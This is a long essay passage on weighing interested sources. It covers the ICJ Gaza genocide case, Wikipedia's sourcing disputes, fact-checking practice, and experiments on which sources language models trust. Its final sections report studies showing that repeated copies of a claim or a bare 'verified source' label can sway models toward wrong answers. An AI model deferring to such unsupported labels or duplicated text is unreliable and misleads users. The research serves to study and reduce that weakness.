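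The ICJ has not decided whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza. South Africa brought that case in December 2023, after Israel responded to the Hamas-led attack of 7 October with a military campaign in the territory. In January, March and May 2024 the court issued binding emergency orders. Among other things, they required Israel to prevent acts of genocide, punish incitement and let in aid. The May order also required Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, though the judges disagreed about how far that requirement went.

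In the first order, the judges decided that Palestinians had a plausible right to protection from genocide, and that there was a real risk of irreparable harm to that right. Many people read this as a ruling that Israel was plausibly committing genocide, which Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later told the BBC was a mistake. The judges had made no definitive findings of fact. Becker notes that they relied heavily on UN agencies' reports. In May 2024 Israel objected that many of these drew on Hamas sources or people whom Hamas had intimidated, and the judges did not answer the objection in their order. This may be a sensible way to treat evidence when people could die during a delay, but it makes the orders poor support for a claim about who was right.

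The final judgment is years away. South Africa has until November 2027 to reply to Israel's arguments, and Israel's next submission is due in May 2029, according to allAfrica's *Israel Has Until 2029 to Answer South Africa's Genocide Case* (2026). Xinhua's *South Africa submits dossier to ICJ over Israel's non-compliance with provisional measures* (2026) reports that South Africa gave the court a dossier in August 2026 accusing Israel of disobeying the emergency orders, but the dossier is one party's evidence.

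In September 2025, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. It found that Israel had committed four of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention, including killing and the deliberate creation of deadly living conditions, and that genocidal intent was the only reasonable inference. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) uses the same "only reasonable inference" test for intent, but the commission applied it under a lower standard of proof, reasonable grounds. The commission is not a court, and its findings do not bind the ICJ.

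Amnesty International had reached the same conclusion in December 2024, and it still called Israel's conduct genocide in *South Africa ICJ Submission Must Spur States to Press Israel* (2026), a statement published on allAfrica. In its 2024 report, Amnesty argued that a state can seek to destroy a group as a way to win a war, and that reading the ICJ's test too narrowly would make genocide almost impossible to prove in wartime. Amnesty's Israeli section did not accept the finding. In July 2025 B'Tselem, an Israeli human rights group, also accused Israel of genocide. Accusing one's own country can harm the accuser, but B'Tselem has campaigned against Israeli policy towards Palestinians for decades, so its conclusion was less surprising than the same accusation from an Israeli minister would be.

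Israel rejects the charge. It says it is fighting Hamas, not the Palestinian people, that it warns civilians and lets in aid, and that Hamas hides among civilians. Its foreign ministry called the UN commission's report false and said the report relied on Hamas. Some of these replies concern facts that outsiders can check against other records, such as how much aid entered Gaza. Others offer a different explanation for acts that Israel does not deny, and a court would have to decide whether that explanation is reasonable.

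The Myanmar judgment helps both sides. It supports Amnesty's view that a military aim does not rule out genocide. But EJIL: Talk! points out that most of the Rohingya victims were already in the army's power when it killed them, while most deaths in Gaza came from the fighting. An attack can count as killing under the Genocide Convention even if the law of war allowed it, but whether an army obeyed that law can affect what judges infer about its intent. Six of the fifteen judges thought the killings in Myanmar could have another explanation, so nobody can confidently predict how the court will rule on Gaza.

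In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. The warrants did not mention genocide, but this is only weak evidence in Israel's favour, because a prosecutor may choose the charges that are easiest to prove. An army's conduct can also be unlawful even if genocide is not proven.

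### When a court has a stake

An ICJ judgment is final, so the parties can't appeal, though they can ask for a revision if an important new fact emerges. The judges can still be wrong or have an interest in the outcome.

A state with no judge of its own nationality on the International Court of Justice may choose an additional judge for its case. For *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), The Gambia chose Navi Pillay and Myanmar chose Claus Kress. Pillay had also chaired the UN commission that accused Israel of genocide. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found in 2005 that the court's judges tended to favour the states that had appointed them. Any biases of the two chosen judges may roughly offset each other, but the other judges also have nationalities, and governments vote in their elections.

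A judge's votes can show whether this loyalty decided the matter. Aharon Barak, whom Israel chose for the South Africa case, voted in January 2024 against most of the emergency measures but for those on incitement and humanitarian aid. Those two votes are more informative than the others because Israel had opposed the whole request. Published dissents also help, because anyone who suspects the majority in the Myanmar case of bias can check the six dissenters' reasons against the same evidence.

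Pressure can also give judges a stake they did not have when they took the job. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several ICC judges, some of them over the warrants for the Israeli leaders. A ruling made under such pressure deserves more weight if it goes against the state applying the pressure, and closer scrutiny if it favors that state.

An inquiry controlled by an interested party lacks that independence. In 1943 Nazi Germany announced that it had found mass graves of Polish officers in the Katyn forest and blamed the Soviet Union. The Soviet government set up a commission under a famous surgeon, Nikolai Burdenko, which dug up bodies, heard witnesses and reported in 1944 that the Germans had killed the officers. At Nuremberg, Soviet prosecutors then charged German leaders with the massacre, but the judges left it out of their verdict. In 1990 the Soviet government admitted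 that its own secret police had killed the officers.

Germany was an interested source with an appalling record, but it was right about who had killed the officers. The Burdenko commission had doctors, witnesses and a formal report, but Stalin's government had appointed its members and controlled the site, and nobody on the other side could question the witnesses. A reader in 1944 could have known about these flaws in the commission without knowing who was guilty. The Nuremberg judgment, which did not mention the killings, was a better guide than the commission's confident finding, as long as readers did not take the omission as an acquittal of the Soviet Union.

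## How do fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors handle interested sources?

Fact-checkers and Wikipedia editors work largely from documents that anyone can read, so a model can copy more of their methods than of a court's. Unlike many judges, they can't compel witnesses, and they often publish while a dispute is still going on, whereas a judge can spend years on a case.

### What fact-checkers promise

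The Poynter Institute, an American journalism school, runs the International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations. Outside assessors judge each applicant against 31 criteria, and the network's advisory board reviews the assessment.

The International Fact-Checking Network's *The commitments of the Code of Principles* requires members to use "the best available primary, not secondary, sources" where suitable ones exist, and to explain any exception. A member checking the toll of the market strike should read the ministry's casualty list rather than a newspaper's summary of it. Members must also check the key parts of a claim against "more than one named source of evidence", unless only one source is relevant. A separate European code has a similar rule for a check's central claim, according to Full Fact's *International networks*. The Network's code also requires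 members to disclose a source's interests if readers might reasonably think those interests affect its accuracy.

Like the Evidence Act of 1843, the code allows interested sources and leaves the audience to weigh them. It gives no guidance on how far to discount them. It also does not require sources to be independent of each other, so a fact-checker could satisfy the rule on multiple sources by citing two NGOs that interviewed the same witness.

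Members must apply the same standard whoever made the claim, but the results can differ between speakers. A fact-checker who asks both governments for records might accept State B's death certificates and reject State A's unsupported denial.

### A fact-check of a story that ministers repeated

After the Second World War, Italy lost the city of Pula to Yugoslavia, and many Italians left. According to a well-known story, communist militants threatened a strike and so kept a refugee train from making its planned stop in Bologna on 18 February 1947. Later versions added violent attacks on the passengers. Italian politicians, including Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni, have repeated the violent version, as Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) reported in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame*.

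In October 2025, Nicoletta Bourbaki, a collective that checks historical claims, published an investigation of reported demonstrations against refugees at Bologna station in February 1947. Until the 2000s, the only known direct witness was Lino Vivoda, who rejected the violent version of the story. The collective found no record of demonstrations against the refugees in the archives of Bologna's police headquarters and prefecture. Local newspapers from that month reported no incident at the station, and neither did *L'Arena di Pola*, a newspaper that later represented the refugees' associations. The collective did find a report in a Catholic newspaper, dated 20 February, that about 2,200 refugees from Pula had stopped at Bologna and received food and help.

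*L'Arena di Pola*'s silence is probably the best evidence against the violent version, because the paper had a reason to publicise an attack on people from Pula. If it had a 0.8 probability of reporting a real attack and would not have invented one, its silence lowers the probability of an attack from 0.50 to 0.17. The silence is weaker evidence against Vivoda's version, since a train that merely failed to stop might not have made the news. The Catholic paper's report contradicts Vivoda more directly, unless it described a different train.

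The collective is an interested source too. It is affiliated with Wu Ming, a group of writers influenced by Marxism, and the story blames communists. Other researchers can visit the same archives, so the collective's politics matter mainly because they may have led it to leave something out. One of its members, Salvatore Talia, declared his affiliation and asked Italian Wikipedia to delete its article on the incident. The editors refused, but they began rewriting the article and removed three unrelated pictures, including one of a Holocaust train.

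### Lateral reading

Fact-checkers often start by leaving the page they are checking and looking up what others say about its author. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, education researchers at Stanford, named this lateral reading. For *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), they watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford students judge websites.

In one task, the participants compared articles about bullying from two organisations. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a small group that broke away from it in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy the more reliable source, but only half of the historians and 20% of the students did. The historians and students tended to stay on the page, where a professional layout,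 scientific references and an official-sounding name made the College look respectable. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs and found out who ran the College.

The study had so few participants, and its groups differed in so many ways, that it can't show that lateral reading caused the difference. A later field study by Wineburg and colleagues, *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), is better evidence that people can learn the method and benefit from it. Among its 499 high school students, those who received six lessons on evaluating websites improved more than those in ordinary classes.

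Lateral reading shows who a source is and what stake it has, but a group with an agenda can still give sound advice about bullying. The method also works less well when everyone who has written about the source is an interested party. A user who looks up the NGO that investigated the market strike may find that State A's officials call it a front for State B and State B's officials praise its courage.

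### Wikipedia's rules

Wikipedia editors rely on what reliable sources have already published instead of investigating events themselves. They may not add anything else to an article, even if they are certain of it. A biased source can still count as reliable if it has a reputation for checking facts and correcting errors.

When reliable sources contradict each other, editors should attribute each claim to whoever makes it. But they should state an uncontested fact without attribution, because "the ministry believes that the market is in State B" would make the location sound doubtful. Each view gets space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, so a view that appears in hardly any of them may get a sentence or nothing.

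Under these rules, it matters a lot which sources count as reliable. Since 2018, editors of the English Wikipedia have kept a public list summarising their past discussions of sources that come up repeatedly. The table's entries for state media come from one page of that list, *Reliable sources/Perennial sources/8*.

| Source | What it is | Editors' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | China's state news agency | No single rating. Generally reliable for facts, except where China's government may have a reason to use it for propaganda |
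| Voice of America | The US government's international broadcaster | Generally reliable, though some editors doubt its independence |
| Wen Wei Po | A state-owned newspaper in Hong Kong | Deprecated, which means that editors should almost never cite it, because it has published falsified information |
| Amnesty International | A human rights group | Generally reliable |
| Anti-Defamation League (ADL) | An American Jewish group that campaigns against antisemitism | Generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and generally reliable on most other subjects |

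Editors thus judge the three state outlets by their conduct as well as their ownership. The rule for Xinhua depends on how much the Chinese government has at stake in a claim. An editor could cite the agency for a railway's opening date, but should look elsewhere for an account of an anti-government protest. Editors also accept Xinhua as a source for Chinese officials' positions, just as the ministry in State B is the right source for the contents of its own casualty list.

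About 120 editors debated the ADL's rating for two months in 2024. The administrator who summed up the debate found substantial evidence that the group had acted as a pro-Israeli advocate and published misinformation on the conflict without retracting it. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations also objected.

A rating can go out of date when a source changes management, so Wikipedia editors rate some sources separately for different periods. They consider the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, generally unreliable until 2018 and generally reliable since a new editor took over in 2019. The rating for Voice of America was based on discussions up to 2024, before the Trump administration put most of the broadcaster's staff on leave in March 2025.

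Editors act on the ratings. Baigutanova and colleagues found in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two-thirds after editors deprecated or blacklisted its source. But the list covers only the English edition. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, so a model that reads several editions may encounter accounts of the same event based on incompatible sources.

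### The "Gaza genocide" article

In December 2023 an editor created an English Wikipedia article about allegations of genocide in Gaza. After two months of debate, editors renamed it "Gaza genocide" in July 2024. By late 2025 its opening sentence described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing the claim to anyone. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) noted that Wikipedia's wording matters beyond the site because chatbots draw on it heavily.

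On 28 October 2025 an administrator locked the article so that only administrators could edit it. Five days later Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote on the discussion page that the article broke the neutrality policy by asserting a highly contested claim. Several news outlets, including Gizmodo, wrongly reported that Wales had locked the page. Gizmodo corrected its story.

Wales wanted the article to attribute the genocide claim. According to Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias*, he suggested opening it by saying that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected the characterization of Israel's actions in Gaza as genocide". He also asked editors to separate facts about conduct and casualties from the legal label.

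Other editors replied that the wording reflected dozens of hours of discussion. One asked why Wikipedia should give partisan governments and commentators the same weight as the UN and human rights scholars, whom the editor considered largely impartial. Wales answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." The Signpost, Wikipedia's community newspaper, recorded the exchange in a draft article. Wales argued that when major governments, analysts and NGOs disagree, editors should document the debate and not take a side.

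The two sides disagree about whose dissent makes a claim contested. Israel's denial, like State A's, is weak evidence because it was predictable. If a denial were enough to require attribution, any state could make Wikipedia's account of its crimes more tentative by denying them. This supports the editors who wanted to state the claim without attribution.

But some of the dissent is less predictable. Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister, has accused Israel of war crimes without calling them genocide, and some scholars also reject the label. The article also goes further than any international court has by stating genocide as fact, which supports Wales's position.

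Wales's suggested sentence has a weakness too. It would be true whether half of the experts accepted the label or nearly all of them did, so readers could not tell how expert opinion was divided.

Each side also questioned the other's motives. CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights group, joined other organisations in a letter calling Wales unfit to comment, citing his declared support for Israel and a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. Critics of Wikipedia have accused pro-Palestinian editors of coordinating their work, and the site's arbitration committee has banned editors on both sides from the topic for misconduct. Neither the accusations nor the bans settle the argument about attribution, which anyone can judge by reading the policy and the article. In November 2026 the article still opened by stating the genocide as fact.

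### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes, on the social network X, relies on ratings from users instead of a list of sources. Users propose short notes to add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes' helpfulness. Software then looks for notes that people with different viewpoints both find helpful. In simplified form, it fits this equation to the ratings:

*predicted rating = average rating + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

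The software estimates viewpoints from people's ratings of other notes. Suppose the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and supporters of State B have a viewpoint of 1 and supporters of State A a viewpoint of −1. All of State B's supporters give a note that blames State A for the market strike a 1, and all of State A's supporters give it a 0. The equation fits these ratings if the note has a viewpoint of 0.5 and a helpfulness of 0. This remains true if State B's supporters outnumber State A's by nine to one, although the note would then easily win a simple vote.

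Another note points out that a video of the strike comes from an older war, and everyone rates it 1. Its viewpoint score is 0 and its helpfulness score is 0.5. Under X's published method, a note generally needs a helpfulness score of about 0.4 to appear under the post, so only the note about the video appears.

This method makes it hard for one camp alone to get its notes shown. But if State A's supporters reject the note blaming State A, users won't see it even if it is true, so a missing note is poor evidence that a post is accurate. People who usually disagree can also make the same mistake, and the main division among X's raters may have little to do with a war between two distant states.

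The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which users had proposed accurate notes. On 209 of them, or 74%, X had not shown those notes to all users. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, and X had sued it, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Such failures are likely, though, because the method relies on agreement between opponents, who seldom agree about elections.

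### Who checks the fact-checkers?

Fact-checkers, like advocates, choose what to examine, and this can distort the overall picture. The political scientist Eric Ostermeier studied a year of ratings by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, up to January 2011. Republicans had made about three-quarters of the statements that PolitiFact rated false or worse, although it had checked the two parties about equally often. The ratings alone can't show whether Republicans made more false claims or PolitiFact picked more of their doubtful ones.

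The network's code requires members not to focus unduly on one side and to publish how they select claims. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, told Poynter that checking exactly equal numbers of claims from each side would create a false balance when one side makes more checkable claims. This is a good reason to reject quotas, but it also means that a count of false ratings is not a sound measure of a party's honesty.

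Evidence on whether fact-checkers agree is mixed. In *Checking How Fact-Checkers Check* (2018), Chloe Lim found that PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker rarely examined the same statement. When they did, they mostly agreed about clear truths and falsehoods but much less about statements in between. Sian Lee and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact's and Snopes's verdicts on 749 claims and found only one conflict after adjusting for small differences between the rating scales. These findings are compatible, because two organisations can agree that a claim is misleading but differ over whether to call it "half true" or "mostly false". Agreement may make fact-checkers look more accurate than they are, since they can read each other's work.

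The International Fact-Checking Network has interests of its own. Its parent, the Poynter Institute, also owns PolitiFact, one of the organisations the network certifies. The network lists Angie Drobnic Holan, who used to edit PolitiFact, as its director. Outside assessors and published criteria reduce this conflict of interest but don't remove it.

The term "fact-checker" does not by itself guarantee independence. In November 2024 the Global Fact-checking Network, a new association, published its *Code of Responsible Fact-checking* (2024) in Moscow and invited media, bloggers and any member of the public to sign. Its founders include TASS, Russia's state news agency. The older network refuses to certify organisations whose editorial work a state controls. A model that treated everything labelled a fact-check as independent could therefore count a government's claim and the same government's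 confirmation as two sources.

### What a model can copy

A model with web search can do much of this work. It can look up who runs an NGO, trace a death toll back to the ministry that first published it, and disclose the ministry's stake. It can also check a source's rating on Wikipedia's list, though it should read the reasons and dates too.

Other steps require access that search does not provide. Many police files from 1947 exist only on paper, so somebody had to go to Bologna and ask for them. Finding out how State B's ministry counts unidentified bodies may take a phone call, and a frightened witness may speak only to a reporter who can promise to protect their name. If nobody has published the results of this work, a model can only list what remains unchecked.

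Corrections are also difficult for a model because it gives its answers in separate private conversations. The network requires its members to correct mistakes openly and to try to make sure that people who saw the original see the correction. Gizmodo could add a note to its story about Wales for returning readers to find, but a user who has closed a chat window won't learn that the model's answer was wrong unless the company contacts them. An editor also has a name and a reputation to lose, while only the company that runs a model can answer for the model's mistakes.

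## Which sources do models trust in controlled experiments?

A model that searches for news of the market strike has to weigh State A's denial against State B's accusation, even if it has no instructions for doing so. Researchers study how models do this by attributing the same claim to different sources. If a model's answer changes with the attribution, the model has a source preference, a tendency to favour a claim because of who supposedly made it.

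### Invented facts from invented sources

In a test with real sources, a model may favour a newspaper's account over a ministry's only because the newspaper's version appeared more often in its training data, not because it trusts newspapers more. For *Whose Facts Win?*, Jakob Schuster, Vagrant Gautam and Katja Markert avoided this problem by making up both the facts and the sources. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth or the location of a headquarters, to create 7,440 pairs of conflicting but equally plausible descriptions. They attributed the descriptions to invented government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users.

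Thirteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, read both descriptions and answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail. The researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer and calculated:

*source preference = probability of answer A with both sources named − probability of answer A with no sources named*

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.55 when it sees no sources. If A comes from a civil registry and answer B from a social media user, the probability of A rises to 0.70. The model's preference for the registry is the difference, 0.15. Subtracting the 0.55 removes any preference for A that has nothing to do with the sources. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first.

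All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. The combined ranking put governments first and newspapers second. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers, but a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

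This ranking is reasonable for the questions in the experiment. A civil registry ought to have accurate birth dates, and it has no obvious reason to falsify them. But the experiment did not test cases where the agency has a stake in the answer. A model that applied the same ranking to the market strike would rank State A's denial above a stallholder's account simply because State A is a government.

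Most of the models also chose a side when they had no good reason to. The researchers repeated the test with a third option, "Can't be answered", which was arguably correct. The three OLMo models gave this option an average probability of 1.3% or less. One Qwen model gave it 59% without named sources and 46% with them. The ranking of sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models.

What a model says about which source is more credible is an unreliable guide to which one it follows. The researchers made 195 comparisons between what models said about two sources and how they answered when those sources conflicted. In 139 of them, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one shown in the answers, but stronger. In 38, a clear preference reversed between the two.

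The models were released in 2024 and 2025 and had to answer at once, without reasoning step by step or writing a reply. All the questions were in English, and the facts came in tables. A current model that can reason and search might behave differently.

### Repeating a claim

The ranking did not hold when the same information appeared twice. In a further test, the researchers set one table from a government agency against information from social media users, the least trusted source type, which they presented in three ways.

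| What the model saw against the government's table | Average change in source preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.90 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.04 |
| One table with two users named above it | 6.17 |

Every model switched to the social media version when shown two copies of the table, even if both copies came from one user, but the models kept to the government's version when there was one table with two names.

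A careful listener would give some weight to a second user but none to a second copy, which is almost the opposite of what the models did. When they saw two copies, changing the second user's name added only about four points to the effect. Most models even preferred a repeated table with no source to a single table with a source.

This could matter more than the ranking when a search returns a dozen articles that repeat State B's toll. But the experiment used exact copies, and real articles usually vary their wording, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

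The researchers tried telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and to ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then trained a copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one repeated a table. The training reduced this quantity:

*0.2 × (difference from the original model's answer when nothing repeats) + 0.8 × (difference from that same answer when a table repeats)*

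The copy learned to answer as the original would have without the repetition. This training, together with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55, in a comparison between a government and an unnamed source. The copy kept 72.5% of the original preference for the government. It had trained only on newspapers and private individuals, so what it learned carried over to other types of source. But this method preserves whatever ranking a model starts with, including too much trust in ministries.

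### Real news outlets

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models with the names of real sources. They presented two versions of a story with the same meaning, credited them to different outlets and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. Larger models generally had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other.

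The models' preferences depended on the subject, often sensibly. When choosing papers for a seminar, they picked those credited to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health topics and 19% of the time for computer vision. Other results are harder to defend. One model preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the prompt used its full name, but in only 53% when the prompt used its X handle. Some models also treated an outlet's age differently depending on whether the prompt gave its age in years or its founding date.

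In a more realistic test, the models chose among three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The 3,855 events came from AllSides, a website that collects coverage from across the American political spectrum. Most models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When Khan and colleagues swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with them, and the models chose right-leaning articles more often under other outlets' names. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the skew and sometimes increased it.

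Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, found a similar pattern in the articles that models cite. They gave five models 1,340 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event, and calculated:

*citation preference = (left-leaning citations − right-leaning citations) ÷ all citations*

The scores ranged from about 5% to 11%. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 9.15%, meaning about 55 of every 100 citations went to the left-leaning article. Ordinary search methods showed little or no such lean on the same articles. Removing the outlets' names greatly reduced the models' preference, and swapping the names almost reversed it. Two instructions to avoid bias generally increased it.

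GPT-4o identified an article's political leaning 64% of the time from the text alone and 99.8% of the time from the outlet's name alone. The correct answers came from AllSides ratings of the outlets, not of the individual articles, so a model given the name could get almost every answer right just by remembering the ratings.

Neither study shows that the preferences are mistaken, since an outlet's political leaning is weak evidence of how often it is wrong. Dai and colleagues therefore advise against simply hiding the names, which would also hide useful evidence about credibility. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models trust the right sources. It compares how much a model changes its answer in response to a source with how reliable that source is, and reports a weak relationship. A model might fail such a test because it misjudges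 which outlets are reliable, or because it judges them correctly but doesn't use that knowledge when answering. Better information about sources would help with the first problem but not the second.

### When the message does not fit the source

The experiments on news outlets treat a model's preference for a source as applying to whatever that source says. Other experiments suggest that the source's effect can depend on whether it would be expected to make the claim.

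In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics, then rated how much they agreed with each one under ten conditions. One condition named no author, and others credited the statement to a person from France, China or the United States. When no author was named, the models' average agreement was above 90%.

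Crediting the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. Agreement fell most in the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points overall and 24 points on international relations. On international relations, it also fell by 14 points in xAI's Grok 2 and 3 points in OpenAI's o3-mini, while the drop in the French model Mistral was not statistically significant.

DeepSeek gave a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% agreement when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support China's official position that Taiwan is part of China. It treated a private individual as a representative of the government. But a Chinese citizen who supports Taiwan's independence may be taking a serious risk, which is a reason to think the statement is sincere.

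On the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese person and slightly less with those from an American, so a general distrust of Chinese people does not explain all the results. Loi suggests that the Taiwan result occurred because the position did not match what the model expects from the source.

*The Argument and the Letterhead* (Loi, 2026) tested this idea in a study whose design and main comparisons were registered in advance. Five chat models and one specialised evaluator gave 2,976 ratings of six short arguments about American AI policy, Germany's limit on government borrowing and Swiss nuclear energy, though not all of them rated every topic. Each rating came from a separate request so that a model could not compare its answers. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which rated two arguments about AI policy on a scale from 0 to 1.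 Some requests credited an argument to the anti-war group CODEPINK and others to College Republicans, a conservative student organisation.

| Argument | Rating under CODEPINK | Rating under College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | 0.28 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | −0.02 |

If Sol simply liked one group more, its ratings would follow this formula:

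*rating = strength of the argument + preference for the source*

Subtracting one group's rating from the other's for the same text cancels out the strength of the argument. If the model's preferences between the groups are fixed, the remaining difference must be the same for both texts. If Sol favoured College Republicans by 0.28, the civil rights argument should also have gained 0.28 under their name, but it lost 0.02. The gap between the two differences, about 0.30, is called an interaction. Neither a fixed preference nor a difference in quality between the arguments can produce it on this scale, because a difference in quality would raise or lower both groups' ratings together.

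A likely explanation is the mismatch between an anti-war group and a national security argument. But the groups also differ in fame and expertise, and Loi did not vary these separately. The study also had no ratings of the argument without a named source, so it can't show whether Sol lowered its rating for CODEPINK or raised it for College Republicans. Two Claude models and Sol showed interactions above 0.05 on both the German and Swiss topics, while GPT-4o and the specialised evaluator showed smaller interactions than that on every pair.

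A model that gives less weight to unexpected statements could wrongly discount State A's admission that it had struck the market. The model would be right to check whether the admission was genuine, but a single score mixes that question with the separate question of how much a genuine admission proves.

Models do not always react this way. In one of Loi's earlier, exploratory conversations, Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument for loosening Germany's borrowing limit at 0.65 when no source was given and 0.75 when it was attributed to Christian Lindner, a former finance minister known for strict budgets. Its stated reason was that such a change of mind suggested severe economic problems. People in the experiments on unexpected speakers often responded similarly. In eight of the 26 conversations, however, the source made no difference, and Loi could not tell why.

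In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), the effect of a source's authority also depended on the content of the claim. Four models moved slightly towards clearly false claims when a more authoritative source supported them, and furthest when the source was the World Health Organization. But they moved further away from absolutist claims, which allow no exceptions, as the source became more authoritative. Perhaps the models treated such claims as unlikely to come from a careful health agency.

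### The word "verified"

Models may trust a source even if it is unnamed. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a short note attributing a particular wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the previously correct answers. Only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no increase in wrong answers. The affected models included GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, so the problem was not limited to small or old models.

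Following the note is sometimes reasonable. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, a model is 80% sure of its own, and verified sources are right 95% of the time. The odds that the model is right start at 4 to 1. If a verified source gives the other answer, those odds are multiplied by 0.05/0.95, which lowers the probability that the model is right to about 17%, so it should change its mind. But nothing in the experiment supported the label, and if anyone can write "verified" next to a claim, the word adds no information and the model should remain 80% sure.

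Kumar and Chopra also tested different wordings on five open-weight models. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers, and a verified source changed the most. In most of the eight models, a user's claim to be an expert had less effect than a verified source, even when both gave the same wrong answer.

Companies have tried to train models not to agree with users just to please them. Kumar and Chopra wanted to know whether this training would also stop models from deferring to sources. A model represents text as long lists of numbers. They took the difference between the average numbers for prompts with and without the verified-source note, and called it a source direction. They found a user direction in the same way. While a model was answering, they could remove the part of its numbers that lay along either direction.

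In three open-weight models, removing the source direction reduced agreement with a wrong source by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user direction reduced it by at most 11 points. A model could therefore learn to resist a mistaken user and still accept a mistaken document.

A related intervention, which targeted signs of authority in general, cut agreement with wrong sources from 42.7% to 5.2% in the Qwen model but had almost no effect on the Gemma model. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the models still learned from correct sources afterwards. A model that ignored every source would also resist wrong ones, but it could not report news that broke after its training.

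### Government against NGO or court

No published experiment appears to set a government directly against an NGO or a court over a disputed fact. *Whose Facts Win?* includes governments but not NGOs or courts. Pradhan and Goley had four sources, including a senior authority and an outside institution, disagree about a figure in an office chat. They varied how the sources presented their figures and how many sources agreed, but not what each source had to gain.

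The closest result comes from Loi's exploratory conversations, in which models rated the argument that governments should worry most about hostile uses of AI and threats to national security. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it 0.78 when it was attributed to Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, 0.35 when it was attributed to the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association that campaigns for digital rights, and 0.65 when it had no source. GPT-4o rated it 0.82 for the agency and 0.70 for the club. Both models rated the agency's version higher, even though the agency arguably has a stake in an argument for more government attention to its own field.

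This is weak evidence about disputes between governments and advocates. Each model saw all the versions in a single conversation, so its earlier answers may have affected later ones. The club was also an unlikely source for the argument, which may explain its low score better than its status as an advocate. And the models rated the strength of an argument rather than deciding whom to believe about a fact.

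A better experiment could use Loi's crossed design with two invented states. Suppose that State A admits that it fired on the market but disputes the toll. It gains if people believe that 12 died, and State B gains if they believe that 43 did. A model would see one figure from one government in each conversation and say how likely it thought the figure was. Researchers would compare this with its answer when the same figure had no source, and call the change the source's effect. They could then calculate:

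*response to stakes = (State A's effect on 43 − State B's effect on 43) − (State A's effect on 12 − State B's effect on 12)*

Suppose that the higher figure gains 0.30 in probability when State A gives it and 0.10 when State B does, while the lower figure gains 0.05 from State A and 0.25 from State B. State A's advantage is then 0.20 for the higher figure and −0.20 for the lower one. The difference is 0.40, so the model gives more weight to statements against interest. A model that preferred State A by 0.10 for both figures would score zero, because the preference would cancel out.

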